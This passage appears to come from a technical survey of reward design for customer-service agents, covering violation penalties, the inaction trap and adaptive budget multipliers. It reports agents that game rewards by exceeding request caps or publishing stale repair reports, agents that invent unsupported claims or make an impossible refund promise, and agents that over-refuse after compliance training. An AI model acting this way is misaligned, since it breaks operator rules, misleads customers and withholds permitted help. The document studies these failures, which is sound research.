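The agent took about three times as many productive actions as the other and committed less than a fifth as many violations, so it was clearly not avoiding violations by doing nothing. But both agents failed nearly nine in ten tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would reduce success in a model that usually completes its tasks. Li and Shi acknowledge this limit.

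More activity also does not guarantee more finished work. In a software-repair experiment, the path signal raised productive actions from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the model, which had solved almost no bugs before, solved no more. Part of the increase occurred because the model earned credit for running tests and editing files. A service agent could likewise make more lookups without fulfilling more requests.

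### When breaking a rule earns more

In Mia's case, an agent that cancels without consent completes the same task as one that asks. Sometimes a violation raises the task reward, for example when customers tend to leave before the agent can act on their consent. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks that can all be completed within the rules, but in each one some way of breaking the rules earns more reward than any compliant solution.

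The main tasks concern limited resources. In one, the agent completes jobs by combining local computation with requests to an outside service. The instructions cap the number of requests, but the tools let the agent exceed the cap and finish more jobs. In another task, the agent must repair something and publish a report that the repair passed its checks, but it can publish an old report instead.

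Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on the reward

R − λI,

where R is the graded task reward, I is 1 if the agent broke any rule, and λ is 1. Unlike Yu's formula, this charges the same amount for one violation as for ten. An agent that has already broken a rule therefore has no further reason to be careful, but a long dialogue can never cost more than λ, which weakens the incentive to stop early.

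The penalty λ must exceed the extra task reward a violation can bring, so that the best compliant solution scores highest. It must also stay below the break-even penalty, above which the agent does better by refusing. For the weak agent, whose break-even penalty is 0.75, a violation that gains 0.2 leaves a range from 0.2 to 0.75. If a violation gained 0.8, any fixed penalty large enough to deter it would also make refusal the better choice at the agent's current skill.

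Shen tested each model on the tasks with limited requests, in 48 attempts under the restricted cap and 48 with expanded permission. A safe completion reaches the task's minimum goal without any violation. The amount of work is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Attempts with a violation, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
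| Work done, restricted | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, expanded permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Lawful use of the added permission | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The penalised agent did slightly more work under the restricted cap than before training, and when Shen raised the cap, it used the added permission in 93.8% of attempts, so it had not become passive. The agent trained on the task reward alone did more work in the restricted setting, but largely by exceeding the cap.

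The penalty's effect on real work was less clear in the repair tasks. Under restricted permission, the agent trained on the task reward alone broke the rules in all 48 attempts and scored 0.072 for actual repairs, while the penalised agent never broke them and scored 0.808. With expanded permission, the penalised agent scored 0.813, below the original model's 0.926. The penalty prevented the collapse that the task reward caused but did not improve on the original model.

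Adding the penalty late was less effective. Shen continued training a model that had already learned to exceed the cap on requests. It broke the rules in 34 of 48 attempts after further training with the penalty, compared with 44 after further training on the task reward alone. Violations can also become common when only a minority of training tasks reward them. When a quarter of the tasks did, 97.9% of attempts on the restricted request tasks contained a rewarded violation after 128 updates.

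The model started far from the inaction trap, reaching the minimum goal in all 48 restricted attempts before training. If the task reward is roughly equal to the work done, its break-even penalty was about 0.675/0.271, or 2.5, well above the λ of 1. Every task also had a compliant solution, so the agent never had to refuse an ineligible request. The experiment shows that a penalty can coexist with useful work in a capable agent, but not that the same penalty would be safe for a weak one.

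### Credit for saying something useful

An agent can also break the rules in what it tells customers, for instance by promising a bonus that no record supports. Penalising unsupported claims gives the agent another incentive to do little, because its safest options are to answer briefly or transfer the customer. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in an agent that answers questions about a company's referral programme.

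Their reward compares the agent's answer with two things. Precision, p, measures how well the records and documents that the agent retrieved support its claims. Coverage, c, measures how much of the human operator's original reply the answer includes. Only about 75% of the claims in operators' replies had full support in sources the agent could access, so the others do not count towards coverage. The core of the final reward is

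p(0.3 + 0.7c).

A fully supported answer earns 0.3 if it covers nothing and 1 if it covers everything. An answer with no support earns 0, however much it covers. The full reward also includes a bonus for retrieving relevant documents and deductions for breaking response rules or missing the customer's need.

The table compares versions of Qwen3.6-27B on 500 conversations. The error rate is the share of text answers that make an unsupported claim, distort the evidence or break a response rule.

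| Training | Error rate | Answered in text | Met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 77.6% | 61.8% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 81.2% | 86.8% |
| Imitation of filtered examples | 13.6% | 60.2% | 80.4% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 88.9% | 71.5% |

Rewarding precision alone made the agent more evasive, and rewarding coverage alone let it make things up. The final reward produced the fewest errors and the most text answers, but it met the customer's need less often than imitation did, since an accurate answer can still address the wrong question.

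The reward rules for transfers may have contributed to this. A transfer earned a reward only if the customer's last message contained words typical of a request for a human, or if the question needed no document search and no rollout in the group had looked up customer data. Even then, it earned less if another rollout in the group had given a better text answer. This discourages needless transfers, but a transfer can also earn 0 when the agent needs it because it lacks the authority to act. The final agent used transfers, clarifying questions and exits to other departments in a combined 11.1% of conversations, while GPT-5.5 used transfers and exits alone in 23.0%. Some of the additional text answers may therefore have gone to customers who needed something else.

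When the agent correctly admits that it cannot answer, coverage counts as at least 0.5, so a fully supported refusal earns at least 0.65 before deductions. Without this minimum, unanswerable questions would push the agent towards a safe but unhelpful reply or an invented one.

A live experiment suggests that the agent did more than close conversations. With about 17,500 conversations per group, the agent closed 80.8% without a human, compared with 63.3% for an older rule-based bot. Fewer customers returned within 48 hours (28.9% versus 34.1%), which may mean that more of them got the help they needed. The test compared whole systems, including new documents and tools, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the reward. The agent also had no write calls, so the result does not show that the same balance would work for refunds.

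Training on examples needed a similar balance. When Stoianov and colleagues removed examples with errors from the imitation data, the error rate fell from 19.5% to 13.6%, but text answers also fell, from 70.5% to 60.2%, and exits rose from 15.2% to 22.9%. In *ToolRLA*, preference training on compliance at first made the agent refuse too often, in 8% of cases. This rate fell to 1.5% after the developer added about 300 pairs that favoured a helpful answer over an overcautious one and strengthened the term that keeps the model close to its earlier version.

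### A small penalty beside a reward for the right call

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on τ-bench airline tasks, rewarding each turn as well as the outcome. A tool call that exactly matches one in the expected solution earns 1. A write call that does not match loses 0.1, and a read call that does not match earns 0. The transfer tool counts as a write call, so a needless transfer also loses 0.1.

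With these values, attempting a write call raises the expected reward if the call's chance of being right exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The agent therefore has little incentive to stop acting when the penalty is small relative to the credit. The exception is a group in which no rollout makes a correct call. Dividing by the standard deviation can then again turn a small loss into a strong signal against write calls.

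Modecrua and colleagues chose these values after a first attempt failed. They had given a reward of 0.3 for any read call and 0.1 for any write call, and a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the airline tasks of τ²-bench fell from 58.0% to 54.0%. In the training dialogues, read calls were equally common in successes and failures, while unmatched write calls were more common in failures. They therefore set the reward for read calls to 0 and penalized unmatched write calls.

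With the new values, the model's pass rate rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. The same model reached 68.0% with an outcome reward alone when the algorithm computed advantages turn by turn, so most of this gain did not come from the penalty. The remaining 1.5 points correspond to 3 of 200 test dialogues. Consistency improved more, as the agent passed all four attempts on 53% of tasks, up from 44%.

Modecrua and colleagues do not report total write calls or transfers before and after training. They give tool calls for only one task, in which a customer flatters the agent while asking for two cancellations and a flight change. The original model got neither of the two expected actions right in 56 turns, and the trained model got both right in 28. The trained agent therefore still acts on at least some requests. But the overall gain is 23 dialogues, and an agent can pass some airline tasks by leaving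 the database unchanged. Without the total counts, readers cannot rule out that part of the gain came from the agent learning to act less often.

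## Budgets and penalty weights that adjust during training

A fixed penalty works only within a range that shifts as the agent improves, and developers often have to find a value by trial and error. They can instead limit how often the agent may take a costly action, and let a program adjust the penalty during training until the agent stays close to that limit. This suits many businesses, because an operator usually knows how many vouchers or refunds it can afford but not which penalty weight λ would lead to that number.

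### How the penalty follows the limit

Write R for the agent's average reward for useful work, C for its average cost per dialogue and δ for the limit. The developer wants to

maximise R subject to C ≤ δ.

The standard method attaches a multiplier, λ, to the limit and looks for the solution of

min over λ ≥ 0, max over agents: R − λ(C − δ).

Since δ is a constant, the agent trains on R − λC at each step, which has the same form as u − λv. But λ now rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the average cost is below it.

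In theory, a fixed λ would work as well as one adjusted during training if the developer knew the right value. This rarely helps, because finding that value can be as hard as the original training problem, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, applied the adaptive method to customer service. After each training step k, they compute the error eₖ = Cₖ − δ and update the multiplier:

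λₖ₊₁ = clip(λₖ + K_P eₖ + K_I Σe + K_D Δe, 0, λ_max)

Here Σe is the sum of all errors so far and Δe is the change in the error since the previous step. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the weight of the proportional, integral and derivative terms, and the clip keeps λ between 0 and a maximum.

Take a limit of 30%, a proportional gain of 1 and no other terms. If λ is 0.50 and the agent takes the costly action in 40% of dialogues, the update gives

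0.50 + (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.60.

If the higher penalty brings the rate down to 25%, the next update gives

0.60 + (0.25 − 0.30) = 0.55.

This simple update tends to overshoot. λ keeps rising while the agent exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the agent gets back to the limit and then pushes the rate too low. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw the constrained quantity swing back and forth this way in simulated robots. They call the simple update integral control, because λ is a running total of past errors. To dampen the swings, they add a proportional term that depends only on the current error, and a derivative term that raises λ while the constrained quantity is climbing, even before it reaches the limit. With an added proportional term of gain 1, λ in the example would go to 0.70 and then to 0.50, so it would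 respond faster in both directions.

The two formulas use the same names for different things. Stooke and colleagues recompute λ from the three terms at every step, while Gao and colleagues add the terms to the old λ. In the second formula, the proportional term therefore acts as an integral term, and the integral term accumulates errors twice. The errors sum to 0.05 after the two updates above, so an integral gain of 0.07 would keep adding 0.0035 to λ at every step even if the rate then stayed at exactly 30%.

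If the penalty weight λ overshoots and rises above the break-even penalty, a service agent may stop taking the action and not start again when λ falls.

### The food-delivery experiment

Gao and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained agents to handle complaints about late, damaged, missing or incorrect food orders. The agent's only costly action was issuing a voucher, which it could do at most once per conversation. It could not pay refunds or send a new meal, so it could only talk in its remaining turns. The limit allowed vouchers in up to 30% of dialogues.

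A language model played the customers, using profiles drawn from anonymised real conversations. The profiles described how a customer communicates, how readily they give information, how they approach conflict and how stable their mood is. Each customer wanted one of four things: a full refund and nothing else, preferably a refund, any compensation, or an acknowledgement of the problem. At the end, the customer rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

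The agent's reward for each turn combined this final rating with that turn's process score, minus λ if the agent issued a voucher. Another language model gave the process score, using criteria such as whether the reply suited the customer and the stage of the conversation. The penalty λ started at 0 and could rise to 5.

In one comparison, Gao and colleagues changed only how the penalty worked. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter agent.

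| Penalty during training | Voucher rate | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adaptive | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The test had 240 dialogues (80 customers, three rounds), so the 30% limit allowed 72 vouchers. The adaptive agent issued 74, two over the limit. The agent with the fixed penalty issued 59 and had the least satisfied customers of the three, so it withheld too many. A simpler adaptive update, without the three-term controller, ended at 34.5%.

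The differences in satisfaction are less certain than they appear in the table. An agent without a penalty could behave exactly like the adaptive one, so a limit should not raise the best achievable reward. The gap of 0.14 points may be due to chance, or the penalty may have helped the agent find better ways to handle complaints. The adaptive agent's rating had a standard deviation of 0.10 over the three test rounds, and Gao and colleagues do not report repeated training runs.

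They also do not give the value of the fixed penalty. A lower one might have brought the agent closer to 30%, so the comparison shows only that this fixed penalty was too high. It does not test an adaptive penalty against a well-chosen fixed one. Spoor and colleagues made that comparison on eight simulated robot tasks, trying 25 fixed values of λ on each and comparing the best one for a given cost limit with two adaptive updates. No method was consistently best. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the three-term controller ended at an average cost of 27.5 and the simple update at 9.1, though Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of the controller's gains.

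#### Whether the limit holds after training

λ affects the agent only during training. Afterwards, nothing keeps the voucher rate near the limit if the customers change. The test above used a difficult mix of customers and a different user simulator from the one used in training. With an easier mix, the 7-billion-parameter agent issued vouchers in 34.6% of dialogues. A 14-billion-parameter agent trained the same way stayed below the limit with both mixes, at 27.5% and 28.7%, and its customers were more satisfied (3.05 and 3.21).

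An operator with a strict limit therefore needs to monitor the live rate and could also leave a margin, for example by training with a limit of 25%. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of a margin because individual training runs often break a limit that the runs meet on average.

In the training runs that Gao and colleagues plot, the agent recovered from an early jump in λ. It first issued many vouchers, then λ rose sharply and the voucher rate dropped. As λ fell, the agent issued more vouchers again, and with a 30% limit the rate settled at about 28%. With a 20% limit, λ jumped a second time around step 70 before the rate settled near 20%.

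The penalty also did not make the agent avoid other actions. In τ²-bench's retail setting, which supplied no training tasks, the 7-billion-parameter agent carried out 233 of the expected actions, compared with 169 for a version trained only on example dialogues.

#### When changing λ has no effect

Gao and colleagues add the rewards and the penalty together before normalising, so dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a change in λ, as it can with a fixed penalty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this interferes with an adaptive penalty. If four rollouts earn the same reward but one is penalised for issuing a voucher, that rollout's advantage is −1.73 whether λ is 0.50 or 0.60.

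If the developer normalises the reward and the cost separately before multiplying the cost by λ, as Li and Shi do, the voucher's advantage goes from −0.87 to −1.04. Girgis and colleagues found that agents trained this way kept to their limits better without doing worse at their tasks in a grid world, a driving simulation and maths problems. In the food-delivery experiment, satisfaction and process scores also varied between rollouts, so the distortion was probably weaker than in the voucher example.

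### What a budget leaves open

A budget limits how often an agent takes an action but doesn't determine which cases it chooses. If 30 of 100 customers who complain deserve a voucher, an agent can meet a 30% limit by giving vouchers to those 30 or to 30 others.

The rest of the reward determines who gets the vouchers. The agent gains by issuing one whenever doing so raises its other rewards by more than λ. For example, a voucher might raise the satisfaction reward by 0.3 for a patient customer whose meal never arrived, and by 0.8 for an insistent customer with no evidence. If λ is 0.55 and satisfaction is the only other reward, the agent would compensate only the insistent customer.

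Gao and colleagues counteract this with the process score. One of its criteria gives the agent 0 if it offers a voucher before it has enough information to judge the complaint. But they do not report how many vouchers went to customers who deserved one, so the lower voucher rate could mean the agent became more selective or just less generous.

An agent can also avoid a costly action by making a promise that training doesn't penalize. In one example dialogue, a customer calls the food terrible, refuses to send photos and demands a refund. The trained agent withholds the voucher but promises to start the refund process immediately. It cannot pay refunds, and its instructions forbid promises it cannot keep. The promise does not raise the voucher rate, and the agent still scored 12 out of 12 for logic.

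#### Limits for individual cases

Averages can hide serious violations when costs can be negative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose any response with a cost above 0 is unsafe, and a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an early use of such limits in training language models, still limits the average cost because it is hard to guarantee that every possible response is safe.

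Peng and colleagues replace each negative cost with 0, so that very safe responses can't make up for unsafe ones. The average in the example becomes 2.5 and the penalty stays in force. But the average can never drop below the limit of 0, so the usual update never lowers λ.

The same happens if a developer sets a limit of zero on forbidden write calls. Each mistake raises λ, nothing lowers it, and it may eventually exceed the break-even penalty. A limit of 2% would let λ fall again, but it would allow some violations. If an operator can't accept any, a program that blocks forbidden calls is more reliable than a penalty.

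The penalty can also vary by situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network that learns a separate multiplier for each state the agent can be in. In the food-delivery setting, λ could then be higher for a complaint without evidence than for one with a photo.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, studied budgets that apply to each task, such as a maximum number of steps or tool calls. They point out that an agent under a limit pooled across tasks can exceed tight budgets and compensate on generous ones, so they learned a separate penalty for each budget size and compared this with simpler rewards. The table shows how far, on average, each method's success rate within the budget fell below the best method's.

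| Reward | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Learned penalty for exceeding the budget | 7.46 |
| −1 for exceeding the budget, even after a success | 6.00 |
| Credit only for success within the budget | 3.33 |
| Learned penalty plus one that grows with the excess | 2.92 |

Giving credit only for success within the budget worked much better than the learned penalty alone, and almost as well as the best method. The reward of −1 generally produced the best compliance, but agents succeeded less often. Lamb and colleagues suggest it made agents hesitant near the limit. The agents wrote code or moved through a grid world, so the methods may rank differently in customer service.

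### Caps on transfers and refusals

A developer could use the same method to cap transfers or refusals, but Gao and colleagues did not test this. Unlike a voucher, which always costs money, a transfer or refusal is sometimes the only correct action.

In the earlier test of 100 tasks, 10 cases needed a human. An agent could meet a 10% cap on transfers by making 10 needless ones. If 20 cases needed a human, the same cap would push the agent to handle half of them itself. A threshold that weighs the harm of errors against the burden of transfers would let the number of transfers grow with the need. A cap on refusals has the same problem. With 30 ineligible requests and a 20% cap, the agent would have to mishandle at least 10 by granting them, transferring them or ending the conversation.

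A hard cap is stricter still. *Learning to Trust* (2025) describes an agent that can ask for suggestions only a set number of times. If an operator capped daily transfers this way, customers who called late in the day might not reach a human no matter how much they needed one.

A cap also doesn't stop the agent from never transferring anyone. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem in agents that should ask for help when a task is ambiguous. Its training reward includes a gate that keeps agents from learning never to ask.

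In simulated training, a developer can set narrower limits because the tasks' labels show which cases need a human. One multiplier could keep transfers of eligible requests below 2%, and another could keep missed transfers below 5%. False denials would need their own limit. Girgis and colleagues' method allows several such limits, each expressed as a rate.

### Why the outcome reward is still needed

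Without the task reward R, a positive penalty weight λ leads to the inaction trap, just as a fixed penalty does on its own. An adaptive λ falls towards 0 once the cost is below the limit, but at 0 all behaviour earns the same reward, so the agent still has no reason to help anyone. It could stay within the limit permanently by ending every conversation immediately.

The food-delivery study offers partial evidence, because Gao and colleagues trained one agent on the process score alone, without the satisfaction reward or the voucher penalty. Its logic score was slightly higher than that of the full method (10.21 compared with 10.07 out of 12), but satisfaction fell to 2.42 and the voucher rate rose to 41.2%. The agent had learned to follow the procedure without settling the complaints. They did not train an agent with the voucher penalty but without the satisfaction reward, the combination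 most likely to lead to inaction.

Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of the outcome, since a customer may be happy about a refund that will never arrive. If an agent can make write calls, a developer can base R on a check of the database and on how the agent handled the case, and use the multiplier only for costs that need a limit.
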